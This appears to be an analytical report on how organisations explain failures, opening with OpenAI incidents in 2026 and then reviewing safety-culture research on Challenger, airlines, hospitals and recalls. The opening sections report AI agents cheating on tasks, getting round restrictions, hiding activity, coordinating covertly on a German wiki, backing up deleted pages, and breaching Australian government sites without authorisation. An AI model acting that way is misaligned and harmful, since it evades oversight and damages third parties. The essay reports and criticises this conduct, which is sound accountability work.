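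The monitoring, one of OpenAI's main repairs, may work less well on Astra, a new model the company introduced in early September, a little over a week after the report. Nolan reported that in OpenAI's own tests, Astra's chain of thought revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than earlier models' had. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing that result. It later shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision covered in a later section.

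### The wiki incident

On 4 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had kept another incident private (Seetharaman and Satter, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*). Beginning in May, OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a publicly editable German site for programmers. The agents used the site to share ways to cheat on tasks, get round restrictions and hide their activity. When a moderator began deleting their pages in June, the agents created backups. The site had received only about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

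Four outside researchers, not OpenAI, revealed the incident after some of them searched the internet in late August for signs of stray AI agents. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI. The researchers found that the activity had stopped abruptly after visits from addresses connected with the company, and inferred that staff had discovered the agents and shut them down.

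Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. If so, they probably knew when the company published its August report, only nine days before the Reuters story. OpenAI would then have been keeping a similar failure to itself when it published its most candid account yet of a safety failure, and readers who took that report as a sign of general openness would have been wrong.

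OpenAI gave several reasons for its silence. A spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face, so it would not have belonged in a report on that incident. This argument is weak because the same report included other unrelated activity. It described events in May, though OpenAI had no evidence connecting them to the attack, and it covered the intrusion into OpenAI's own network "to provide a more complete account".

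OpenAI also considered the wiki incident similar to misalignment that it had already disclosed. The comparison has some merit, because in August OpenAI had written that agents sometimes learned to communicate through improvised channels during training, and had given an invented example. But it had called such cases rare, and readers could not have guessed that they included thousands of messages on somebody else's website. Even if the behaviour was the same, a second large message board was relevant to whether the first was an outlier.

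The third reason was that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard* that its disclosure practices "need to expand". OpenAI had published its postmortem on graded reasoning without any standard requiring it, though the industry did lack a standard and many AI companies would probably have stayed silent too. Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that American law should cover such incidents. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when.

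After the Hugging Face incident, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. Refusing to discuss an incident when asked directly is harder to excuse than failing to volunteer it.

OpenAI disputed one part of the Reuters story outright. Four people had said that when some of the company's investigators tried to widen their inquiry, others there, including legal advisers, resisted. "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false," the spokesperson replied. This denial covers only the legal team and only the investigation. Nolan reported that unnamed employees had also described pressure from executives to keep quiet. Neither side has published documents, so the only evidence is the word of anonymous sources and of a company with an interest in the answer.

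On 9 September, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that the agents had gone well beyond the German wiki. The same day, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about what he called a "more sprawling and significant campaign" than the company had disclosed (Blumenthal, 2026). He was also troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing. Those reports are fair in that OpenAI had limited METR to certain dates and topics, though it had shared data generously within those limits.

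### The reporting framework and the apology to Australia

The day after the Reuters story, OpenAI wrote on X that it was "past time" to define when and how it would share misalignment incidents, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard*. OpenAI promised a framework within weeks and published one on 16 September, when it also disclosed six more incidents.

OpenAI kept that promise quickly, and outsiders can now hold the company to its framework. It may have published the six incidents because it has become more open, or because it wanted to publish before somebody else did. Publishing them may also make OpenAI look worse than companies that disclose less.

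A week later, on 23 September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public that OpenAI's agents had entered Australian government websites without permission. In June the agents had broken into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, but they did not reach individuals' medical records. The government learned of the breaches almost three months after they happened, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026).

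In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, OpenAI apologised and wrote that its models had acted without authorisation and that it "should have handled our response better". It had not apologised in its first post about Hugging Face, and this time it also accepted blame for what people at the company had done after the breach. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company again conceded that it had mishandled the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

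In its first post, in July, OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack as something that would become more common as models improved. Its later statements also pointed to wider problems. After the wiki incident, it cited the industry's lack of a standard, and to Australians it described "a new kind of cyber incident which represents an emerging global challenge". These statements are probably true, since other companies' agents have misbehaved in similar ways, but they also make one company's failure sound like a general problem of the period. Australia's complaint about late notice had little to do with the novelty of the technology.

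The agents began using the wiki in May and entered the Australian sites in June, before OpenAI made any of the changes it announced after July, so neither incident can show that those changes failed. The incidents are better evidence about how OpenAI handles disclosure. In an update to its July post, OpenAI had said it would continue to notify the owners of affected services directly. It may have been slow to notify the Australian government partly because it discovered the breach late, but it accepted that it should have done so more promptly once it knew.

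## How explanations affect what an organisation learns

OpenAI first blamed the Hugging Face break-in partly on a flaw in another firm's software, and later also blamed its own handling of warnings. These problems need different repairs, because patching the software would not have made anyone act on the alert of 27 June. If explanations affect safety, they probably do so by influencing which repairs a developer makes.

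### From a named cause to a repair

When the pharmacy chatbot harms a customer who typed a weight in pounds, its managers can blame the customer or the form that accepted the number. Their choice has at least four effects.

| | If managers blame the customer | If managers blame the form |
|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | Customer support, which closes the case | The engineers who designed the form |
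| What changes | The form gets a warning label | The form asks for a unit and rejects unlikely weights |
| What staff report | An engineer who sees a similar fault elsewhere doesn't bother to mention it | The engineer reports it, because the last report led to a repair |
| What managers watch | How many customers ignore the label | How many unlikely weights still get through |

A good explanation may not lead to a safer product. An organisation may not investigate an event properly if its managers don't regard it as a failure. *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, points out that investigators went through 30,000 documents and recommended 29 changes after the Columbia accident, while the same kind of foam loss on Atlantis a few months earlier had led to a minimal inquiry. Investigators can also stop too early. Space Today's *20 years after Columbia shuttle tragedy, NASA pledges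 'acute awareness'* quotes the Columbia board's complaint that investigators too often blame only "the last step in a complex process".

Staff may also hide the next problem if they expect punishment. When the management scholar Amy Edmondson asked executives how many of their organisations' failures deserved blame, they usually said 2% to 5%, but they said 70% to 90% were treated as blameworthy. An American government audit suggested that workers leave up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses unreported, partly because they fear discipline or losing a bonus.

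Finally, managers may watch only for the cause they have already named. After AECL blamed a small switch for one Therac-25 overdose, it told the next hospital that its machine could not have caused the patient's burns.

### Reason and Westrum on safety culture

The psychologist James Reason divided safety culture into four parts in his 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*. In a reporting culture, staff tell managers about their own errors and near misses. They do this only in a just culture, where they know which acts managers will punish and trust them not to punish honest mistakes. In a learning culture, managers draw the right conclusions from the reports and are willing to make big changes. In a flexible culture, experts take over from their superiors in an emergency.

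He did not want organisations to stop blaming people altogether, because staff lose respect for a system that excuses recklessness. He recommended that managers decide whether to blame someone by asking if a colleague with the same training would have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing the person will not prevent a repeat. For Amazon's outage, the test would be whether other engineers would have given Kiro the same permissions, which Amazon's statement about "user error" doesn't address.

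The sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organisations by how they handle information, especially bad news.

| Type | What happens to people who bring bad news | Who takes responsibility | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathological | Managers punish them | People avoid it | A search for a scapegoat |
| Bureaucratic | Managers ignore them | Each department looks after its own part | A judgement about who broke the rules |
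| Generative | Managers train people to do it | People share it | An inquiry into the causes |

Westrum also listed six responses to a warning. Managers can silence the person who raised it, isolate that person, play down the news by putting it "in context", fix the one case, fix all similar cases, or look for the underlying causes. He called playing down the news "public relations" and thought it less healthy than fixing only the one case. On this view, how a company frames its failures reflects its culture.

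These are ideal types, and one company can contain all three. On the published facts, OpenAI's handling of the June alert looks more bureaucratic than pathological, because staff let the test continue but no one is known to have been punished for raising the alarm.

### The O-rings on Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings, and the designers had not expected gas to damage either seal.

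On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one of the rings. Engineers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, blamed defects in the putty that shielded the ring. They changed the putty and tested how much erosion a ring could survive. In the tests, rings still sealed with more damage than the flight had caused. The engineers concluded that some erosion was acceptable, especially since there was a second ring.

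In January 1985 a shuttle launched after unusually cold weather, and gas got past a primary O-ring. Thiokol told NASA that the cold had made this more likely, but that the flight had followed the worst temperature change in Florida's history, and it judged the problem acceptable. This explanation treated the failure as an edge case, but Florida had another severe cold spell the following January. On a flight in April 1985, gas got past another primary O-ring and eroded its backup. NASA imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for each later flight.

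The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the joints were at least as warm as on the coldest earlier flight, 53°F (12°C). NASA managers objected that the evidence was inconclusive, since gas had also leaked on a warm day. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found a clearer pattern when it included the flights without damage. O-rings were damaged on all four launches below 65°F, but on only three of about 20 warmer ones.

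In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, and had not knowingly broken rules to keep to a schedule, as the popular account held. In her account, they noticed each departure from the design, explained it and accepted it, which made a slightly larger departure seem normal the next time. She called this the normalisation of deviance.

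Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster shows how a partly true explanation can do harm. The putty in the booster joints did have defects, and the cold was unusual. But each explanation also led engineers to expect more damage on the next flight, so more damage worried them less. Vaughan may have been too kind to the managers, one of whom told Thiokol's head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

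### Evidence that organisations learn from failures

In *Failing to Learn*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied the rocket launch industry, where it is usually obvious whether an attempt has failed. strategy+business reports that they analysed more than 4,600 launches across nine countries from 1957 to 2004, including 426 failures. Using logistic regression, they found that organisations with past failures were less likely to fail again.

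They also estimated that after a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. At those rates, 70% and 4% would remain after three years. Some of the loss probably comes from staff turnover. NASA's *From the Chief Historian* (2023) observed that little of the agency's management from the time of Columbia remained 20 years later.

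Madsen and Desai argue that an organisation may learn much less if it looks for scapegoats or shifts the blame. This is plausible, but the figures on learning and forgetting come from launch records, which don't show whom each organisation blamed.

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, came closer to studying explanations. They took 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents at 310 US airlines between 1983 and 1997, and sorted the causes in federal investigators' reports into 23 categories. They then measured how varied the causes were with an index:

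*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of causes in category *i*. An accident with a single cause scores 0. One with two mechanical faults and a pilot error scores 0.64, and one with a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10.

Airlines whose accidents and incidents had more varied causes over the previous three years had fewer accidents and incidents afterwards, allowing for factors such as the airlines' size, age, profits and number of earlier events. Airlines averaged about 4.1 events per 100,000 departures. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within each event predicted 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures. The same increase in variety across all of an airline's events predicted 1.66 fewer, or about 40% of the average.

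Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that an airline finds it harder to settle for "blame the pilot" when its accidents have varied causes. An executive told them about two accidents at his airline within a year. In one, a pilot had taken off without de-icing the plane, and in the other, mechanics had forgotten to replace covers on the engines. Because the accidents looked different, the airline looked for what they had in common and found that the pilot and the mechanics had been hurrying to meet its goal of on-time departures. If it had only disciplined them, it would have kept that goal.

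In line with this idea, airlines whose accidents had more varied causes later had fewer pilot errors. But the pilots themselves may have learned more from varied accidents, and the data could not separate the two possibilities. The effect was also absent at the largest airlines.

Airlines sometimes learned from simple explanations too. Airlines that had more single-cause accidents later had fewer single-cause accidents of the same type. An airline should not invent complications when a fault has only one cause.

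Both studies may overstate how much organisations learn. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) tested the usual statistical model, which predicts failure from the numbers of past successes and failures, on random data in which no learning had occurred. The model produced statistically significant results about half the time, instead of the expected 5% or so.

The problem arises because each stretch of data between two failures is a run of successes followed by one failure, so within each stretch the failure always comes when the count of successes is highest. Past successes therefore appear in the model to raise the risk of failure, and past failures appear to lower it, which offsets the effect of the successes.

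Bennett and Snyder then looked at nearly 112,000 American liver transplants. With the usual model, they found signs that hospitals learned from deaths. When they used a model without the flaw, they found that a patient was, if anything, more likely to die within a day of surgery if the hospital's previous patient had.

They list both the launch study and the airline study among those with similar models, though they don't claim to have refuted either. Their criticism seems more damaging to Madsen and Desai, who counted past successes and failures in this way. Haunschild and Sullivan's main result concerns the variety of causes, not the number of events, but airlines with more events also had more varied causes (the correlation was 0.82). An airline that had three unlucky years would score high on variety and then probably improve anyway. Controlling for the number of events removes some of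 this problem, but perhaps not all.

### Safety climate and accidents

Researchers usually study safety culture through safety climate, meaning employees' perceptions of their employer's safety policies and practices. They measure it with questionnaires, asking employees, for example, whether managers value safety and communicate about it.

Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, combined 90 studies of workplaces such as factories, hospitals and oil rigs. Of all the factors they examined, the safety climate shared by a group of workers had the strongest association with accidents and injuries. Workers' own safety knowledge and motivation predicted whether they behaved safely better than this climate did.

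The associations are real but modest. An earlier meta-analysis by the psychologist Sharon Clarke found correlations between safety climate and injuries of −0.22 in studies that counted injuries before the survey and −0.33 in studies that counted them afterwards. Squaring these figures shows that safety climate accounts for about 5% and 11% of the variation in injuries. A safety survey can therefore help an insurer with thousands of clients, but it is little use for predicting whether one company will have an accident next year.

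Accidents could also affect safety climate. A worker who has just broken a wrist on the job will probably give the employer a lower score. Only about ten of the studies that Christian and colleagues combined followed people or workplaces over time. Most measured climate and safety at the same time, often by asking the same workers about both.

In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) separated studies by whether the injuries happened before or after safety climate was measured. They found that past injuries predicted an organisation's climate better than its climate predicted later injuries. Clarke's figures suggest the opposite, but she had mixed surveys of individuals with surveys of whole groups. Climate and injuries probably influence each other. Beus and colleagues also found that the aspect of safety climate that best predicted injuries was whether workers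 thought management was committed to safety.

The nearest comparison for companies with rare but serious accidents is a 2014 study of American nuclear plants by Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes. They compared safety culture survey answers from nearly 2,900 employees at 63 sites (97% of all sites) with measures of plant performance such as unplanned shutdowns. Sites with better survey scores did better on some measures in the same year, but the evidence for the following year was weaker. With only 63 sites, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a small effect. It also could not test whether culture prevents meltdowns, because none happened.

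### Public accounts and internal ones

Haunschild and Sullivan used causes that federal investigators named, and the climate researchers used employees' questionnaire answers. None of these studies measured what companies told the public, so applying their results to a company's press statement means assuming that the statement resembles what people inside the company believe.

An organisation's internal explanation of a failure is likely to resemble its public one somewhat. Employees read their employer's statements and can see which explanations their leaders prefer. An engineer who thinks the form caused the overdose may keep quiet after the chief executive has blamed the customer on television. Internal documents that contradict the public account can also turn up in a lawsuit, so lawyers may ask staff not to write them. And it is hard to get money to repair a fault that the company has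 denied.

Leaders may also come to believe their own statements. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students to tell someone that a boring task had been fun. Students who received $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than students who received $20, apparently because $1 was too little to justify the lie. If so, a well-paid spokesperson may be the least likely to be convinced by their own statements, but later tests of the theory have had mixed results.

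The Post Office's public account of Horizon clearly matched its behaviour, since it prosecuted the sub-postmasters it blamed.

But a company can also defend itself in public while investigating frankly inside. Different people write the two accounts for different readers, and engineers can still discuss an admission that a lawyer has deleted from a press release. Boeing stressed pilot error after its engineers had decided to redesign MCAS. The two accounts may also differ without either being false. *The Complexity of Failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011) criticises the assumption that investigators can find the one "true story" of an accident in a complex system.

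Aviation provides the best evidence that people in an industry can be candid with each other without being candid in public. In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood their instructions and descended too early, narrowly missing a mountain. They reported the mistake through the airline's new internal scheme, and United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines. About six weeks later, on 1 December, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

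The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up a national reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. It removes names and other identifying details before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally does not penalise a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA has received more than two million reports.

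Many airlines have since added their own reporting schemes, in which representatives of the company, the union and the FAA review each report together. Federal rules limit what the FAA can disclose from these reports. An airline can therefore study its pilots' mistakes in detail while its lawyers contest a lawsuit over a crash. Someone who read only the airline's public statements would underestimate how much it was learning.

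These schemes show that confidentiality encourages people to report, but it is harder to show how many accidents the schemes prevent. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports can mean more errors or more trust. The trust is also fragile. In 2008 the scheme for American Airlines pilots lapsed for a time after the company and the union failed to agree on its terms.

Unlike AI developers, airlines also have outsiders who check their explanations. Federal investigators publish the causes of serious crashes whatever the airline says, and NASA has no stake in hiding a pilot's report. A company that is defensive in public and has no such checks may investigate its failures just as frankly, but outsiders have much less reason to believe that it does.

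California's SB 53 takes a small step in this direction for AI. It requires large frontier developers to let certain employees who work on safety report catastrophic dangers anonymously within the company, and it bars retaliation against them. The company must pass the reports to its officers and directors at least quarterly. Employees can also report to the state's attorney general or federal authorities, but no neutral body like NASA collects their reports and shares the lessons with other developers.

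## Whether public accounts predicted later failures in other industries

Researchers have studied whether companies, hospitals and airlines that speak frankly about their problems do better afterwards. Few researchers could count later accidents, so most used share prices, profits, lawsuits or press reports of hacking instead. Their results suggest that describing a specific action is a better sign of later performance than accepting blame, although no study compared the two directly.

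### Blame in letters to shareholders

The best-known study, published in 2004, is by Fiona Lee, Christopher Peterson and Larissa Tiedens. They analysed letters to shareholders from between 1975 and 1995 by 14 companies in three industries (drugs, food and drink, and industrial equipment). They recorded whether each company blamed bad results on itself, for example on managers' poor decisions, or on outside causes such as a weak economy.

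Companies that blamed themselves had higher share prices a year later, according to Business Journal's *Companies Benefit by Accepting Blame for Poor Performance*. A hypothetical investment in the five companies that most blamed themselves would have earned an adjusted return 14% to 19% higher than one in the five that most blamed others.

With only 14 companies, one or two that happened to do well could account for much of the gap. A share price also partly reflects what investors think of the managers, and Lee suggested that accepting blame makes a company appear more in control. A company can appear more in control without changing its products. Boeing's share price rose after a press release that pointed to pilot error and poor maintenance.

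According to CFO magazine, Tiedens suggested that executives who really believe a mistake was theirs will probably change their behaviour. If so, a sincere admission predicts improvement better than one that a publicist recommended, but shareholders can't easily tell them apart.

*Do top management performance attribution patterns matter to subsequent organizational outcomes?* (Lehmberg and Tangpong, 2018) found no such benefit in a larger sample. Two coders read the letters that 50 American and 50 Japanese companies published after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. They looked for sentences that explained a good or bad result, marked each cause as inside or outside the company, and agreed 90.3% of the time. Lehmberg and Tangpong then compared the letters with the companies' later profits, allowing for size, debt, industry and earlier performance.

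Companies that blamed themselves for bad results did no better or worse than the others. Those that blamed outside causes improved slightly less over the next two years, but this accounted for only an extra 1.8% of the variation in improvement. Blaming outside causes also did not predict how profitable a company was a year later.

Taking credit for good results was the strongest predictor, explaining an extra 5.3% of the variation in profits. Companies usually publish these letters some months into the next financial year, so managers who took more credit may already have known that business was going well.

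Lee and her colleagues had measured share prices, so this was not an exact replication. Lehmberg and Tangpong's sample was only large enough to detect fairly big effects reliably, so they could have missed a small benefit from accepting blame.

Chance, Cicon and Ferris (2015), in *Poor performance and the value of corporate honesty*, got a result closer to the original one. They studied 150 announcements of poor performance between 1993 and 2009, and more than two-thirds blamed outside forces. Companies that blamed themselves then began to recover, while those that blamed outside forces stayed weak, even though the two groups had similar finances and governance beforehand.

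Both groups had also been doing badly for company-specific reasons, so Chance and colleagues concluded that those blaming outside factors were not being truthful. They are probably right in many cases, but an outside event, such as a flood at a company's only factory, can affect that company alone.

If blaming outside factors does harm a company, delayed responses to bad news may be part of the reason. *The Blame Game* (2014), a working paper based on automated text analysis, linked such delays to executives' habit of taking credit and blaming others.

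A newer study is much larger, but it measured how analysts valued companies, an outcome further from safety. It covered more than 35,000 conference calls between chief executives and investors from 2002 to 2013, according to CIR Magazine's *Accountability for performance failure 'boosts stock valuations'*. Analysts valued companies more highly when the chief executive took responsibility for poor results. The researchers argue in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why CEOs need to show more humility when results are poor* that the analysts were right on average, because better chief executives give such explanations. They also advise against inventing an internal cause when the true one is external.

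### Security warnings and later breaches

Computer security is a closer comparison with AI, because the outcome studied is a failure rather than a price. In their annual reports, listed American companies describe the risks they face. *The Association between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk* (Wang, Rees and Kannan, 2009) tested whether the wording of these warnings was associated with later security breaches.

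Researchers searched the press for security breaches between 1997 and 2008 and found 62 companies with at least one. They added 62 randomly chosen companies with no reported breach. The 124 companies had published 77 security warnings in total, with some publishing none and others several. Software grouped the warnings by similar vocabulary, and a second program used the groups to guess which warnings came from companies that later had a breach.

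The guesses were right about 77% of the time. A program that always guessed "breach" would have been right about 56% of the time, because that share of the warnings came from companies that had a breach.

The safer group's warnings included verbs such as "implement" and "prevent", while the other group's consisted mostly of nouns such as "disaster", "failure" and "loss". The 2013 journal version describes the safer group's warnings as having "risk-mitigation themes".

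However, verbs are a crude measure of action. Wang and colleagues reproduce an example warning from Amazon's annual report for 2000. Amazon listed what it needed to do "to prevent system interruptions" and added that viruses could "prevent us from providing services". In part of the study, the researchers classified a warning as action-oriented if it contained a verb such as "prevent", so Amazon's would apparently have qualified. Yet Amazon admitted in the same passage that it had no backup systems or formal disaster recovery plan.

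The 77% may also be too high. Wang and colleagues chose the number of vocabulary groups that gave the fewest errors on these same warnings. They took each breached company's warning from the report just before the breach but took the other companies' warnings from a random year, so some differences in wording could reflect changes over time in how companies wrote.

Even if the figure is right, the method would be poor at predicting which companies will have a breach. The program correctly classified 28 of 35 warnings from breached companies and 20 of 27 from the others. If one company in 100 has a reported breach each year, then out of 10,000 companies the program would flag 80 of the 100 with a breach and about 2,570 of the 9,900 without one. Only about 3% of the flagged companies would have a breach. That is three times the average risk, which an insurer might find useful, but it wouldn't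 justify accusing any one company of carelessness.

When Wang and colleagues added the companies that had given no security warnings, the program put them in the safer group, about 85% of which had no reported breach. Many of these companies presumably held little that a hacker would want. *IT Risk Factor Disclosure and Stock Price Crashes* reports a similar result for 2006 to 2017, when companies that disclosed more technology risk had a higher risk of a later share price crash.

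These warnings describe risks in advance, whereas AI developers explain incidents after they happen. The warnings that Wang and colleagues studied also predate the 2011 guidance that made such disclosures less informative, as the first section noted.

### "Zero accident" slogans

Large construction companies in the UK have advertised their commitment to safety with slogans such as "Zero Harm" and "Target Zero". *Exploring 'Zero Target' safety programmes in the UK construction industry* (Sherratt, 2014) observes that these programmes may inspire some workers but cause others to lose interest, because they think the goal is impossible in such a dangerous industry.

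Sherratt and Andrew Dainty followed this up in *UK construction safety* (2017), which compared serious and fatal accidents at large contractors with and without such slogans. Workers on projects with a "zero" programme appeared slightly more likely to suffer such an accident.

The comparison can't show that the slogans caused accidents. Neucom's *Zero harm safety management and safety differently* objects that Sherratt and Dainty did not know the conditions, practices or culture on any of the sites. A contractor that builds tunnels may be more eager to advertise its safety than one that builds houses, and its work is more dangerous with or without a slogan. Deaths are also so rare that a few accidents could change the result.

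The study gives readers a reason not to treat such a slogan as evidence of safety. "Zero harm" describes an outcome but not what anyone will do to achieve it, even though the number makes it look specific.

### Voluntary and forced car recalls

In a recall, a carmaker discloses a defect and offers to repair it. Carmakers start some recalls themselves, while regulators force others. One theory is that companies learn more when they act voluntarily, because forced action makes them defensive. Another is that a regulator's order makes a complacent company investigate more deeply.

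In *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, Haunschild and Rhee (2004) tested these theories on companies that made passenger cars sold in the United States between 1966 and 1999. They checked whether each carmaker's past voluntary and forced recalls predicted its later recalls. Past voluntary recalls reduced later forced recalls more than past forced recalls did, which supports the first theory.

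A carmaker that recalls its cars early leaves the regulator with fewer defects to act on, so its forced recalls can fall even if its new cars are no better made. A count of crashes caused by defects would measure learning better but be much harder to obtain.

Carmakers may also start some voluntary recalls under pressure from existing news coverage. In *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, Astvansh, Wang and Wei (2022) found that the volume of news coverage affected voluntary recalls for severe defects, but not forced recalls.

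Later studies have not settled the matter. *Learning from Conformance Quality Failures That Triggered Product Recalls*, a study of food recalls, calls the earlier evidence on learning from recalls mixed. It suggests separating manufacturing faults from design faults, which studies of cars and medical devices often combine. Metal fragments in one batch of bread are a manufacturing fault, while a chatbot that gives bad advice because of how it was trained has something closer to a design fault.

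### Airlines' minor incidents and passenger deaths

In *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang tested whether the number of incidents an airline reports is linked to deaths. Airlines that report more incidents might have fewer deaths if safer organisations are more open about small failures, but they should have more if small failures lead to big ones.

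They measured the risk of death on a randomly chosen flight as

*Q* = *V* / *N*

where *N* is the number of flights and *V* adds up the proportion of passengers killed on each. A crash that kills everyone on board adds 1 to *V*, and one that kills a fifth of the passengers adds 0.2. From 1987 to 1996, the long-established national airlines in the United States made 44.7 million domestic flights and had a *V* of 6.63, so the risk was about one in 6.7 million per flight.

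Barnett and Wang compared this risk with non-fatal events at the major US airlines between January 1990 and March 1996.

| Non-fatal events per 100,000 departures | Correlation with risk of death |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

Airlines with more non-fatal events had, if anything, a lower risk of death, but the correlations are weak evidence for this. Only about ten airlines were large enough to count as major, and with ten, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant. Both measures also cover the same years, so the study did not test whether non-fatal events predict later deaths. Airlines have little choice about disclosing a serious accident, so only the figure for minor incidents is much use as a measure of openness.

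More seriously, the airlines may not have differed in safety. USAir had about five times the risk of death of the other established airlines in 1987–1996, but Barnett and Wang calculated an 11% chance that luck alone would give one airline such a large share of the deaths. In the previous decade, USAir's risk had been about a fifth of the others'. USAir had no deaths on domestic flights from 1997 to February 2000, while American Airlines, which had none in 1987–1996, had a fatal accident.

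If all airlines were equally safe, their public statements could not have predicted which one would crash next. A study may also fail to find a link between candour and disasters because disasters are too rare to show which companies are careful.

### Incident reports in English hospitals

Hospitals have far more incidents to count. In England, staff at public hospitals report errors and near misses to a national database. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) examined nearly 5.9 million of these reports from 148 hospital trusts, the organisations that run the hospitals. It used the reports from 2011 to compare the trusts.

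The typical hospital trust had 5.87 reports per 100 admissions. Trusts' reporting rates were unrelated to their death rates, adjusted for how ill their patients were (correlation −0.01), and almost unrelated to patients' ratings of their care (0.09).

In their tables, Howell and colleagues report no significant link between how many reports a trust made and how many legal claims it faced, although they state in their abstract that trusts with more reports had significantly fewer claims. The p-values, which measure how easily chance could produce such a link, ranged from 0.10 to 0.49, and researchers usually require less than 0.05. Trusts with more reports of actual harm had significantly more claims per bed, perhaps because staff are more likely to write a report when they expect a patient to sue.

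Staff surveys help explain why the number of reports was a poor measure of safety. Trusts tended to have higher reporting rates if their staff said that managers encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26) or told them what had changed as a result (0.20). Rates tended to be lower where staff said the trust punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). But the reporting rate was not significantly related to how many staff had recently seen an incident. A high rate may therefore partly reflect how safe staff feel to report, though these correlations are small.

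The database also misses most errors. An earlier check of patients' records found that only about 5% of the errors that had harmed someone were in the database. If staff at one trust report 5% of errors and staff at an equally safe trust report 10%, the second will look twice as dangerous.

Howell and colleagues compared trusts within a single year, so they could not tell whether those that reported more later became safer. Adjusted death rates are also only weakly related to avoidable deaths. Studies over longer periods are not encouraging either. *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* notes that the database had received over 4 million reports, but there was little evidence that care had become safer.

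### Hospitals that disclose errors and apologise

In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began disclosing errors to patients, apologising, and offering compensation when the hospitals were at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new malpractice claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75.

The study had no comparison group of hospitals, and claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan towards the end of the study period. It measured claims and costs rather than injuries. Patients who receive an explanation and a fair payment have less reason to sue, even if the hospital keeps making the same mistakes.

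Encouraging doctors to apologise may not produce even this benefit on its own. Many American states have laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. In 2019 Benjamin McMichael, Larry Van Horn and Kip Viscusi reported that these laws had not reduced doctors' risk of being sued, and had increased it for those who don't regularly perform surgery. An apology may alert a patient to an error without providing the investigation and payment that accompanied apologies in Michigan.

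### Wording, disclosure and action compared

The table sorts the main studies by what they used as a predictor.

| Predictor | Study | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording: who gets the blame | Lee, Peterson and Tiedens | Shares of self-blaming companies returned 14% to 19% more | 14 companies; share prices |
| Wording: who gets the blame | Lehmberg and Tangpong | No benefit from self-blame; slightly weaker improvement after outside blame | Profits; one economic crisis |
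| Wording: blame and detail | Chance and colleagues | Self-blaming companies recovered and others did not | Blame and detail went together |
| Wording: action terms | Wang and colleagues | Guesses about breaches 77% correct, against 56% for always guessing "breach" | 77 warnings; crude measure of action |
| Wording: slogans | Sherratt and Dainty | Slightly more serious accidents with "zero" programmes | Riskier sites may use the slogans |
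| Disclosure: minor incidents | Barnett and Wang | Correlations of −0.10 to −0.34 with risk of death | About ten airlines; same period |
| Disclosure: incident reports | Howell and colleagues | No link with death rates | One year; most errors missing |
| Disclosure and action: recalls | Haunschild and Rhee | Fewer forced recalls after voluntary ones | Early recalls may simply replace forced ones |
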